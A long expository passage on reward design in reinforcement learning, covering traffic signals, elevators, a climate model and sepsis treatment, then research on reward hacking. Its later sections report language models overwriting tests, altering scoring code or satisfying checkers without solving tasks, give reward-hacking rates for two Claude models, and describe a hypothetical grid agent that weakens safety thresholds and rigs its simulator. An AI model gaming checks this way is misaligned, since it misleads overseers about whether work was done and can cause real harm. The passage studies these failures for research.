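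In normal traffic, the delay reward saved each vehicle 1.5 seconds compared with the queue reward but added almost 14 minutes to each pedestrian's wait. The 850-second pedestrian wait mostly reflects the length of the test. If pedestrians arrive steadily during a 30-minute run and never get a green light, they will have waited 900 seconds on average by the end. This could also explain why the figure is identical at all three demand levels, since the number of vehicles makes no difference to pedestrians if the agent never gives them a green light.

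Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton rank the speed rewards first and the queue rewards a close second. In normal traffic, the speed reward in the table saved pedestrians about a second and delayed vehicles by a third of a second compared with the queue reward, so the two performed similarly. In over-saturated traffic, the speed reward was better for both groups. Keeping only the best of ten agents also hides how reliably agents train with each reward, since a reward that worked once in ten attempts could look as good as one that worked every time.

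### Giving pedestrians more weight

For the waiting-time, delay and throughput rewards, Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton also tried pedestrian weights of 80% and 95%. These are the waiting times for vehicles and pedestrians in normal traffic:

| Pedestrian weight | Waiting time | Delay | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.8 / 41.1 | 6.4 / 849.5 | 18.7 / 23.6 |
| 80% | 8.2 / 28.8 | 8.4 / 46.8 | 35.5 / 52.0 |
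| 95% | 8.3 / 19.0 | 7.9 / 26.2 | 26.3 / 101.1 |

With the waiting-time reward, a weight of 95% more than halved pedestrians' waits and delayed vehicles by half a second. The choice of weight mattered more in over-saturated traffic, where pedestrians waited 114 seconds at 80% and 20 seconds at 95%. An operator who tuned the weight in normal traffic might be satisfied with 80% and not discover the long pedestrian waits until traffic was heavy.

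With the throughput reward, giving pedestrians more weight made both pedestrians and vehicles wait longer than equal weights did. The paper does not explain why, but concludes that the right weights depend on the form of the reward as well as on the ratio of pedestrians to vehicles.

The queue and speed rewards also contain such weights, although Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton say an advantage of these rewards is that nobody has to tune them. The queue reward counts one pedestrian as much as one vehicle, however many people are in the vehicle. In the speed reward, halving τₘₐₓ doubles the penalty for pedestrians' waiting until the penalty reaches its maximum of 1. These choices happened to work well at this junction.

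### Phase length and discounting

Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton suggest that speed rewards did well partly because they measure the junction at the moment of a decision. The queue reward is also measured at that moment. Waiting time, delay and throughput build up between decisions, so the size of rewards based on them depends on how long the last phase or extension took.

In a simplified example of why this could matter, ten pedestrians are waiting and nobody else is near the junction. The agent can extend the current phase by 0.6 seconds or change to the pedestrian phase. A change takes ten seconds, and the pedestrians wait for the first five seconds. The discount factor is 0.8 per decision, as in the study.

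| Reward | Return if the agent never changes | Return if it changes now |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time since the last decision | −6 / (1 − 0.8) = −30 | −50 |
| Queue at the next decision | −10 / (1 − 0.8) = −50 | 0 |

Under the waiting-time reward, the best policy is to leave the pedestrians waiting forever. Each extension adds only six seconds of waiting, and the discount factor soon makes the penalty for later extensions negligible. The trained agents did change phases, but this effect would discourage them from doing so.

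Throughput has the opposite bias. Suppose both roads have long queues and a green light lets one vehicle through per second. An extension gives a reward of 0.6, so extending forever has a return of 3. A change gives a reward of 5, because vehicles move for five of its ten seconds, so changing at every decision has a return of 25. The agent therefore gets a higher return by changing constantly, even though this halves the flow of traffic.

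Dividing by the elapsed time does not help if the reward already measures a single moment. A queue of ten would give a penalty of 10/0.6 = 16.7 after a 0.6-second extension, but only 1 after a ten-second change that left the queue as it was. This would again encourage unnecessary changes. In the study, dividing the queue reward by elapsed time raised vehicles' average wait at peak times from 10.7 to 32.9 seconds.

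Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton describe rewards that grow with phase length as theoretically less suitable for a Markov decision process. The more specific problem in the example is that the reward depends on elapsed seconds, while the discount factor applies once per decision. With γ = 1, a reward has to grow with phase length to add up to total waiting time, just as the penalties for unfinished jobs had to include elapsed time.

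### The same junction without pedestrians

An earlier study, *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues, 2020), compared 12 rewards at the same junction, but with vehicles only. It used the same three demand levels and also kept the best of ten agents. The table gives average waiting times in seconds.

| Reward or rule | Low | Medium | High |
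|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, adjusted for demand | **6.1** | **8.2** | **14.3** |
| Queue | 6.6 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| Delay | 6.8 | 9.2 | 15.8 |
| Waiting time | 6.6 | 11.9 | 26.3 |
| Throughput | 28.0 | 51.2 | 55.7 |
| Vehicle-actuated rule | 8.7 | 14.8 | 27.9 |

The speed reward did best and the throughput reward did worst at every demand level. Delay was a reasonable reward here, so its failure in the later study came from adding pedestrians to the task without giving them enough weight.

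At high demand, the agent trained to reduce waiting time produced waits almost twice as long as the agent trained on speed did, even though waiting time was the task metric. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest that the speed reward also penalises vehicles creeping forward in congestion, which the waiting-time reward ignores. The mismatch between seconds and decisions may also have contributed.

Dividing the waiting-time reward by an estimate of demand cut the average wait at high demand from 26.3 to 17.7 seconds. Demand stays constant within a test run, so if the estimate is steady, the division multiplies every reward by the same number and cannot change which policy is best. The improvement would then have to come from easier learning, perhaps because rewards vary less in size between quiet and busy training runs. In the study with pedestrians, however, the same adjustment with equal weights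 lengthened pedestrians' waits at all three demand levels.

### Rewarding a reduction in waiting

Many traffic studies reward the agent for reducing waiting time or delay since the last decision, instead of penalising the current amount. If w is the quantity in question, the reward is wₜ₋₁ − wₜ instead of −wₜ. Adding up the discounted rewards over an endless run gives

w₀ − (1 − γ)(w₁ + γw₂ + γ²w₃ + …).

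The sum in the second bracket is what the agent minimises under the plain penalty. The starting value w₀ is outside its control, and 1 − γ is a positive constant, so the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Agents trained on them can still turn out very differently:

| Study and quantity | Average wait with −wₜ | Average wait with wₜ₋₁ − wₜ |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester, vehicles only: queue | 9.0 | 9.0 |
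| Manchester, vehicles only: delay | 9.2 | 13.5 |
| Manchester, vehicles only: waiting time | 11.9 | 16.6 |
| Mundane and colleagues: waiting time | 320.1 | 4.4 |

The Manchester figures are for medium demand. The last row comes from Mundane, Manoharan and Singh (2026), *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control*, who trained one algorithm on four rewards at a simulated crossroads, with three random seeds each. They argue that rewards based on delay or queues often produce short-sighted or unstable policies. But the agent trained on −wₜ would almost certainly have had a higher return by copying the agent trained on wₜ₋₁ − wₜ, so its policy looks like a failure to learn. (Ending the runs after 1,000 seconds leaves an extra term in the formula, but that term also penalises long waits.) The researchers used the same training settings for every reward, and these may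 not have suited accumulated waiting because it can become very large in a traffic jam.

Taking differences therefore made learning harder or left it unchanged in Manchester, and made it much easier at the other junction. The full results for the second junction show a more consistent pattern for speed:

| Reward | Waiting time (s) | Queue | Vehicles through | Travel time (s) | CO₂ (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
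| Waiting time | 320.1 | 79.8 | 381 | **22.6** | 28,362 |
| Queue | 9.3 | 13.6 | 654 | 49.5 | 16,818 |
| Change in waiting time | **4.4** | 13.6 | 656 | 47.8 | 16,220 |
| Average speed | 16.7 | **13.0** | **664** | 41.9 | **14,337** |

The agent trained on average speed let the most vehicles through and had the lowest emissions, although its reward didn't include emissions. Its lead on emissions is about as large as the variation between seeds for the change-in-waiting reward. Unlike in Manchester, it had longer waits than two of the other agents. Average speed doesn't depend on how long any one vehicle has been standing. If nine vehicles are moving at the limit and one is stationary, the average is 90% of the limit whether the tenth has waited five seconds or five minutes.

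The travel times are misleading. The agent trained on waiting time has the shortest average travel time, even though it let the fewest vehicles through. The average probably leaves out vehicles that never got through, so an agent can do well on it by serving one road quickly and neglecting the other.

Mundane and colleagues call their speed reward "momentum-based" because they can multiply each vehicle's speed by its mass to set its priority. A 12,000 kg bus counts as much as eight cars, and a motorcycle counts as about an eighth of a car. This encourages the agent to keep heavy vehicles moving, but a lorry with one person in it counts as much as five cars. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) describes a 2025 method that counts people instead, with a reward based on the number of travellers delayed, whether they are in cars, on public transport or on foot.

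### Removing terms from a combined reward

*Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* found that queue length and waiting time together made up the second most common kind of reward in the studies it reviewed. Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, tested how much each of these terms contributes at a simulated junction in Kuwait. The study trained agents separately on each version of the reward under the same conditions and averaged the results over five seeds and three demand levels.

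| Reward or rule | Average delay (s) | Average queue |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting and queue terms | 27.8 | 11.7 |
| Queue term only | 30.7 | 12.9 |
| Waiting term only | 32.7 | 13.7 |
| Neither term | 76.6 | 30.0 |
| Vehicle-actuated rule | 41.9 | 17.5 |
| Fixed timing | 49.1 | 20.3 |

With either term alone, the controller beat both conventional controllers, but with neither it did worse than fixed timing. Alsaqabi concludes that the terms are complementary, with one regulating delay and the other congestion. The results don't separate these effects, because the two metrics measure almost the same thing. Delay here means the total time that vehicles spend stationary, divided by the number of vehicles that leave. An average queue of 11.66 over a 24-hour day is about 1,007,000 vehicle-seconds, or 27.8 seconds for each of roughly 36,200 vehicles. Removing one term therefore raises both metrics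 by the same percentage.

A similar comparison, *Reinforcement Learning Traffic Optimization for Smart Cities*, found that a weighted sum of waiting time and queue length did not simply trade one off against the other. This is to be expected if shorter queues usually mean shorter waits.

Alsaqabi's main experiment also helps explain why throughput is a poor reward. Over a day of normal traffic, the learned controller let 36,228 vehicles through, the actuated rule 36,227 and fixed timing 36,223, but their average delays were 27.2, 41.5 and 50.7 seconds. If nearly every vehicle gets through eventually, total throughput barely depends on the policy, just as makespan doesn't depend on the order of jobs on a single machine. An agent trained on throughput then learns mainly from when vehicles get through and how the discount factor weights that timing. Throughput varied greatly at the crossroads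 that Mundane and colleagues simulated, because some controllers left long queues at the end of the run.

### Squaring the waits for an elevator

None of these traffic rewards deals directly with how waiting is shared out. Crites and Barto (1996), in *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, considered four objectives for the elevators of an office building:

- average waiting time
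- average waiting time plus travel time
- the percentage of passengers who wait longer than 60 seconds
- the sum of squared waiting times.

They chose the last because it keeps waits short and also encourages fair service. If two passengers wait 30 seconds each, the sum of squares is 1,800. If one waits 60 seconds and the other doesn't wait at all, the sum is 3,600, although the average wait is still 30 seconds.

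Their description of the reward suggests an even stronger penalty. At every moment, the penalty is the sum of the squared waits so far of everyone still waiting. A passenger who waits w seconds adds w³/3 to the total before discounting, so the single 60-second wait is penalized four times as heavily as the two 30-second waits together. To reproduce the sum of the squared full waits, the penalty at each moment would have to be twice the sum of the waits so far.

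Crites and Barto discounted penalties by elapsed time instead of by the number of decisions, which avoids the mismatch between seconds and decisions. At their rate of 1% per second, leaving the ten pedestrians in the earlier example waiting forever would give a total penalty of 1,000, while changing the lights would give about 49.

They simulated four elevators in a ten-storey building during the afternoon rush, with one agent controlling each elevator. The table compares the agents with two sophisticated conventional methods. ESA searches for the fastest way to clear the building of passengers, and FIM searches for the assignment of elevators that minimises a load function.

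| Traffic and controller | Average wait (s) | Average squared wait | Wait plus travel (s) | Waits over 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Down only** | | | | |
| Learning agents | **14.7** | **313** | **41.7** | **0.07%** |
| FIM | 16.0 | 359 | 47.9 | 0.11% |
| ESA | 15.1 | 338 | 47.1 | 0.25% |
| **Some passengers going up** | | | | |
| Learning agents | **16.9** | **468** | **42.7** | 1.40% |
| FIM | 17.9 | 476 | 48.9 | **0.50%** |
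| ESA | 18.0 | 524 | 50.0 | 1.56% |

The agents' largest lead was on waiting plus travel time, which was not in their reward. They had trained only on downward traffic, and when some passengers went up, the agents had almost three times as many waits over 60 seconds as FIM. Squaring the waits doesn't limit them, so a policy can accept a few long waits in exchange for many shorter ones. Crites and Barto did not train agents on the other three objectives, so their results do not show how much difference the squaring made.

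*DeCoR* (2026) uses a similar idea for street signals. It bases its reward on the longest current wait multiplied by the total length of the queues, with exponential penalties for extreme delays. Even before those penalties, one pedestrian who has waited 100 seconds counts as much as a queue of ten in which the longest wait is ten seconds.

### Climate policy in a small model

In the traffic studies, the main evidence about behaviour is how long people waited. In *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (2023), Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues also recorded which actions their agents took. They used a simplified model of the world with three quantities: excess carbon in the atmosphere, economic output and knowledge about renewable energy. An earlier paper, *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (2019), had shown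 that agents could learn to steer models of this kind towards a sustainable state.

Once a year, the agent can do nothing, halve economic growth, halve the cost of renewables relative to fossil fuels, or take both measures. The goal is a state in which the economy keeps growing on renewable energy. The run ends early if carbon gets too high or output too low. Wolf and colleagues tried three rewards:

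- The distance reward is the squared distance from a danger point, where carbon is at its upper limit, output is at its lower limit and there is no knowledge of renewables.
- The policy-cost reward is the same, but a year with one measure earns half as much and a year with both earns a quarter.
- The sparse reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for crossing a limit and 0 otherwise.

Agents trained with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, had the same mix of actions in their first 50 steps under all three rewards. About 75% of these actions combined both measures, and 25% only made renewables cheaper. The agent trained on the policy-cost reward still acted early because a few years of policy costs led to many good years. Later, when the economy could reach the goal without help, it mostly did nothing.

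In the thesis behind this work, *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (Wolf, 2022), agents trained on the distance reward kept slowing the economy even when they no longer needed to. Wolf suggests that this happened because staying in the simulation longer earned them more reward. The simulation added an estimate of future rewards when an agent reached the goal, but this apparently didn't remove the incentive.

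Changing the reward also affected which algorithms could learn the task. The table shows how often agents reached the goal during training, averaged over three seeds.

| Reward | DQN | Extended DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 59% | **65%** | 12% | 60% |
| Policy cost | 49% | **57%** | 0% | 0% |
| Sparse | **43%** | 24% | 0% | 2% |

A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly instead of choosing the action with the highest estimated value. With the policy-cost reward, both learned to do nothing every year, which earns the full reward in the short run but never leads to the goal. Wolf attributes the failure to too little exploration. The DQN agents show that inaction is not the best policy under this reward, but someone who had tested only PPO might have concluded that the reward encourages it. Wolf did not retune the training settings for the sparse reward, so some of the poor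 results with that reward may be avoidable.

### Treating sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, trained policies on the records of 25,370 stays in intensive care. Every four hours, a policy recommends one of five levels of fluids and one of five levels of vasopressors. They used the same algorithm and settings with four rewards:

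- whether the patient survived
- changes in organ failure and blood lactate, plus survival
- an early-warning score based on vital signs, plus survival
- a reward learned from doctors' discharge summaries.

For the last one, a language model rated each patient's course from 1 to 5, considering recovery and complications as well as survival. On a sample of 150 summaries, it agreed with three doctors about as closely as they agreed with each other. A neural network then learned a reward that gave better-rated courses a higher total.

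Tan and colleagues could not try the policies on patients, so they measured how much each policy's recommendations differed from what the doctors had done, and whether patients fared worse when the difference was larger. For deaths, the association was about equally strong for the policies trained on the survival, organ-failure and discharge-summary rewards. The policy trained on discharge summaries had the strongest association with faster recovery, and the largest difference between policies was in the amount of treatment. The policies ranked in the same order in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, though the associations were weaker.

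Part of the result for treatment follows from the method. If a policy usually recommends low doses, it differs most from the doctors when they gave high doses, so larger differences will be associated with more treatment even if the policy's advice is useless. Doctors also give higher doses to patients who are getting worse. Tan and colleagues adjusted for patients' initial illness severity but not for later deterioration, and they acknowledge that the associations are not causal.

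The choice of reward seems to affect how much a policy intervenes in both the climate model and sepsis treatment. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a sepsis policy that was trained on a clinically motivated reward and, surprisingly, recommended lower doses of fluids and vasopressors for severely ill patients. The first policy learned in *Sepsis World Model* (2019), a simulator built from patient records, took extreme actions, and the simulator's developers changed the reward to discourage them.

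## When the reward is a proxy for what is wanted

The delay reward at the Manchester junction worked well for vehicles alone, but then left pedestrians waiting until the test ended. It was a proxy reward, a reward function that approximates what people want but can differ from it. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent does well on the proxy but badly at what people want. To study this, they usually write two reward functions for one task, training the agent on the proxy and scoring the result with the other, called the true reward.

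### Where two measures part

Suppose 20 cars have to travel 1,200 metres, and one of them has to merge from a ramp. If it merges, all 20 cars slow to 24 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the other 19 drive at 30 metres per second.

| The car on the ramp | Average speed (m/s) | Average journey (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Merges | 24 | **50** |
| Stops for ten minutes | **28.5** | at least 68 |

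In ordinary traffic, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, and drivers rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely. A designer who compared average speed and journey time on recordings of real traffic would therefore find that they agree. But training favors whatever behavior scores highest, and leaving one car stopped on the ramp lowers the average speed only slightly. Training can therefore lead the agent to the rare case in which the two measures disagree.

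### Nine proxies and stronger agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine proxies in four simulated tasks. They made the agents more capable, mainly by using neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger, and measured how the true reward changed.

| Task | Proxy | True reward fell? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | |
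| | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Covid restrictions | Penalises harm to health too little | No | |
| | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (a video game) | Penalises movement too little | No | |
| | Penalises shooting | No | |
| Insulin doses | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

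When the proxy reward was average speed, agents with small networks let cars on the ramp merge, but agents with networks above a certain size stopped those cars on the ramp. The true reward did not decline gradually before this change, so a designer who had tested only the smaller agents would have had no warning.

In the Covid task, the larger agents imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the agents did well on everything the proxy measured. But the true reward also included the political cost of imposing restrictions before the public could see an outbreak.

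The count of five harmful proxies depends on how one measures capability. Pan and colleagues list the Riverraid proxy that penalises movement too little as harmless, but they report that with longer training on it, the true reward first rose and then fell. Five out of nine also can't be used to estimate how often reward hacking happens in practice, because they designed all nine proxies to be wrong in some way.

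They also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of their three detectors had at least one task on which it gave a bad policy a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time. Random guessing would achieve 50%.

### Can a designer rule out reward hacking?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders:

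J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J is the expected return. If no such pair exists, the reward functions are unhackable, and raising the return on one can never lower it on the other. Ties are allowed, so one function may score two policies equally while the other separates them.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy leaves out the kitchen. If each policy cleans a fixed set of rooms, the pair is unhackable, because different proxy scores are at least 1 apart and the kitchen, worth only 1, can cancel that difference but not reverse it. If the proxy also leaves out the bedroom, the pair is hackable, because cleaning only the attic has a higher proxy score than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much to the owner.

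Allowing random choices makes even the first proxy hackable:

| Policy | Proxy (no kitchen) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic every day | **1** | 1 |
| Clean the whole house on 40% of days, nothing on the rest | 0.8 | **1.2** |

Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. Over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. (Their abstract mentions only the second case.)

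The proof compares each policy with a mixture of the best policy and the worst. Cleaning the attic is as good as cleaning the whole house on half of all days under the proxy, but on only a third of days under the true reward. If a mixture cleans the whole house on a share of days between a third and a half, such as 40%, the proxy ranks it below the attic policy and the true reward ranks it above. The two functions can avoid such disagreements only if the two shares are equal for every policy, in which case they rank all policies identically. This version of the argument needs policies that make one random choice and stick to it. Skalse and colleagues use a different argument for policies that choose afresh in each state.

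Restricting the policies can help. If the allowed policies form a finite set, such as the 24 fixed orders of the four jobs, and at least two of them behave differently, then every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some non-constant reward function that is not equivalent to it. But allowing only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not help, because small random variations are still possible.

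The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because a pair of reward functions counts as hackable even if training would never reach the policies that make it so. In their example of an agent that learns to wash dishes, a policy that solves climate change would have a low proxy return and a high true return, but the agent is very unlikely to find such a policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies, a reference policy and the best policy for the proxy. That is closer to what a designer needs to know, which is whether training on the proxy would make things worse than they are now.

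### When to stop optimising

Even if nearly every proxy is hackable, a designer can limit how far the agent optimises it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why the true reward often rises before it falls as the agent optimises the proxy. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose a machine can spend each hour making product X, making product Y or standing idle. The owner earns 1 from an hour of X and 2 from an hour of Y, but the proxy reward is 2 for X and 1 for Y.

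| Stage of training | Share of X | Share of Y | Idle | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| No idle time left | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.67 | **1.33** |
| Training complete | 1 | 0 | 0 | **2** | 1 |

At first, the agent raises the proxy most by replacing idle time with X, which also benefits the owner. Once no idle time is left, it can raise the proxy further only by giving up Y. It ends up earning the owner no more than random choices did.

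The proxy also rises more slowly in the second stage. Karwowski and colleagues measure its gain per unit of change in behaviour, meaning how often the agent takes each action in each state. In the example, this gain falls from 1.41 to 0.71. Their rule is to stop training when the gain drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector (here also 1.41), where θ is the largest angle that the designer thinks could separate the two rewards. The angle between two rewards is a version of the STARC distance. With θ set to the actual angle, 60°, the threshold is 1.22 and training stops at the middle row. If the designer could be sure that the angle was below 30°, continuing would be safe.

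In tests on random pairs of rewards in small environments, such as grids and trees, the true reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of the experiments. Early stopping prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Most experiments had no fall to prevent, so stopping early often lost reward without any benefit. If the designer's limit on the angle is too low, early stopping is no longer guaranteed to prevent a fall.

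### A small error rate and a large loss

A reward learned from people's judgements can be right nearly all the time and still lead training astray. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models such a reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is how acceptable a response really is, and s is some other feature that the reward happens to favour. Suppose α = 1/2 and a language model produces three kinds of response:

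| Response | Share before training | q | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 60% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unacceptable | 39% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unacceptable, with the favoured feature | 1% | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

When one response is acceptable and the other is not, this reward ranks the pair correctly 97.5% of the time. Training with a penalty for moving away from the original model multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/λ), where r is its reward and a smaller λ means a weaker penalty, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The share of acceptable responses rises from 60% to 73% at λ = 0.5, but falls to 50% at λ = 0.25 and 0.3% at λ = 0.1. The third kind of response is unacceptable but has the highest reward, so the model produces almost nothing else when the penalty is weak enough. It was too rare in the original model's responses to affect the reward's measured accuracy much.

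A learned reward can also depend on the agent trained alongside it. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Duan and colleagues) studies learned rewards that fail when reused to train a new agent from scratch. A good result from the first agent is therefore weak evidence that the reward captures the task.

### Staying close to a known policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base their definition of a proxy on how designers choose one, calling a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in situations that arise under a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does.

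The correlation between average speed and the true reward in the merging task depends on whose behaviour supplies the data, which helps to explain why two papers reported opposite results. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation in runs of agents in training, while Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive one in a model of human driving.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the improvement over the base policy:

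gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Here r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, each gain is in standard deviations under the base policy, and χ² measures how far the new policy's states and actions depart from those of the base policy. Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy improves by one standard deviation. If χ² = 1, the true reward improves by at least 0.5 standard deviations, but if χ² = 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward could have fallen.

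They therefore trained agents on the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the base policy. The usual penalty for language models compares only the actions in each state. In the insulin task, an agent can give slightly less insulin than the base policy each time, and the small differences eventually push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty that also compares the states reached can detect this drift. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

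| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Chatbot | Watering robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, usual penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | | 8.54 |

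Every agent did worse than the base policy without a penalty and better than it with the χ² penalty, although in the pandemic task the improvement was small compared with that from training on the true reward. For a chatbot that answers once, comparing states adds nothing, so its two penalties differ only in the formula. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and report results for the one that did best on the true reward. Designers who cannot measure the true reward would have to choose the strength another way, and might get worse results.

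The insulin task also shows that the same goal can be the proxy in one study and the true reward in another. Pan and colleagues used health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward, as it might be for a patient who struggles to pay. Laidlaw and colleagues used health as the true reward and a proxy that put more emphasis on saving money on insulin.

### Passing the tests

Developers now train language models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and code with unit tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Passing the check is a proxy for solving the problem.

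*The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes false negatives, where tests for coding agents penalise a correct solution, from false positives, where they reward a wrong one. Some false positives arise because the tests cover too few cases, and others because the agent exploits a leak, for instance by finding the official fix on the internet.

*TritonRL* (2025) describes training models to write kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. Some models called ready-made functions from the PyTorch library and passed the unit tests without writing a kernel. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists other cases in which models overwrote the tests, altered the scoring code or ended the program early.

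*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* studies a failure that involves no tampering. A model has to find a general rule that covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. A program that just lists the positive examples meets both conditions, so a checker that tests only these conditions will accept it. The paper finds that models trained on such tasks satisfy the checker without doing the reasoning it was meant to test.

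*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) builds such a gap into an experiment so that both reward and full correctness can be measured. The model replaces each of six digits with a two-digit code, giving a 12-digit answer, but the checker tests only the last two digits. A model choosing randomly between the two allowed digits, 1 and 2, would pass one time in four but be fully correct one time in 4,096, so only one in 1,024 of its rewarded answers would be right. Training compares several answers to the same question, as in GRPO, so once they all pass, the model learns nothing more from that question, even if the first ten digits are wrong.

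Developers also measure hacking directly, by giving models tasks that cannot be done honestly. *Reward Hacking*, a page of third-party notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), gives the share of cases in which two models hacked such tasks:

| Task and instructions | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no extra instruction | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Coding, told not to hack | 20.0% | 37.5% |
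| Using a computer's screen, neutral instruction | 13.3% | 24.0% |
| Using a computer's screen, told not to hack | 3.8% | 31.6% |

The newer model hacked less in every row. Telling it not to hack reduced its hacking on both kinds of task, but the older model hacked more often on the screen tasks when told not to. All four coding rates correspond to whole numbers out of 40, so the coding test may have been small. If it was, the gap between 37.5% and 45.0% could easily be chance. Results from tasks without an honest solution are also weak evidence of how often a model cheats when an honest solution exists.

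### Very capable agents

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that the problem becomes catastrophic if an agent is capable enough. They consider a fixed reward function that depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them. In their example, a coding agent runs the software of an energy grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. This makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. An agent that acted at random would lack the skill to do so much damage.

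A designer could patch this particular fault. Marklund and colleagues' main theorem concerns how much information about people's preferences a reward function needs if it is to be safe without such patches:

bits needed ≥ D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2) / p.

V† is the lowest acceptable average true reward. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises the best reward function that contains no information about the task. D measures how different two probabilities are, and p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable single outcome. If V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01 and p is one in a million, the designer has to convey at least 2.3 million bits. That is only about 290 kilobytes, so the argument works only with far more extreme numbers. Marklund and colleagues expect such numbers because one outcome is a whole history of prompts, data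 and logs, which might take terabytes to describe.

The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome does not help predict the value of any other. This is a very strong assumption, since someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike the next. A second theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that the number of bits would still be huge, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. It is usually much easier to bring about some day without a blackout than one exact sequence of sensor readings. In such cases, p is much larger for groups, and much less information is required. The theorem identifies a way very capable agents could fail, but it does not establish that real reward functions contain too little information.

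They also prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy with very little information can improve on the best uninformed policy if the agent's optimisation is limited enough. This agrees with the experiments on early stopping and penalties. They also suggest updating the reward function as people see what the agent does, a case their theorem about fixed rewards does not cover.

### Proxies that work and training that fails

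Many proxies do no harm at the level of optimisation they receive. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. The larger agents shot less but survived longer, and scored more points by passing checkpoints. At the Manchester junction, agents trained on speed produced shorter waits than agents trained on waiting time. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, with some care, people had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. The more recent coding cases show that avoiding it is harder when a model can edit the tests or look up the answer.

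A poor result can also come from training. In Laidlaw and colleagues' watering task, the agent trained on the true reward scored 8.54, while the agent trained on the proxy with the χ² penalty scored 9.17. The true reward was also used for scoring, so it can't be blamed for the lower score. In the climate model, too, some algorithms learned to do nothing under a reward that other algorithms used successfully.

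## How people choose among candidate rewards

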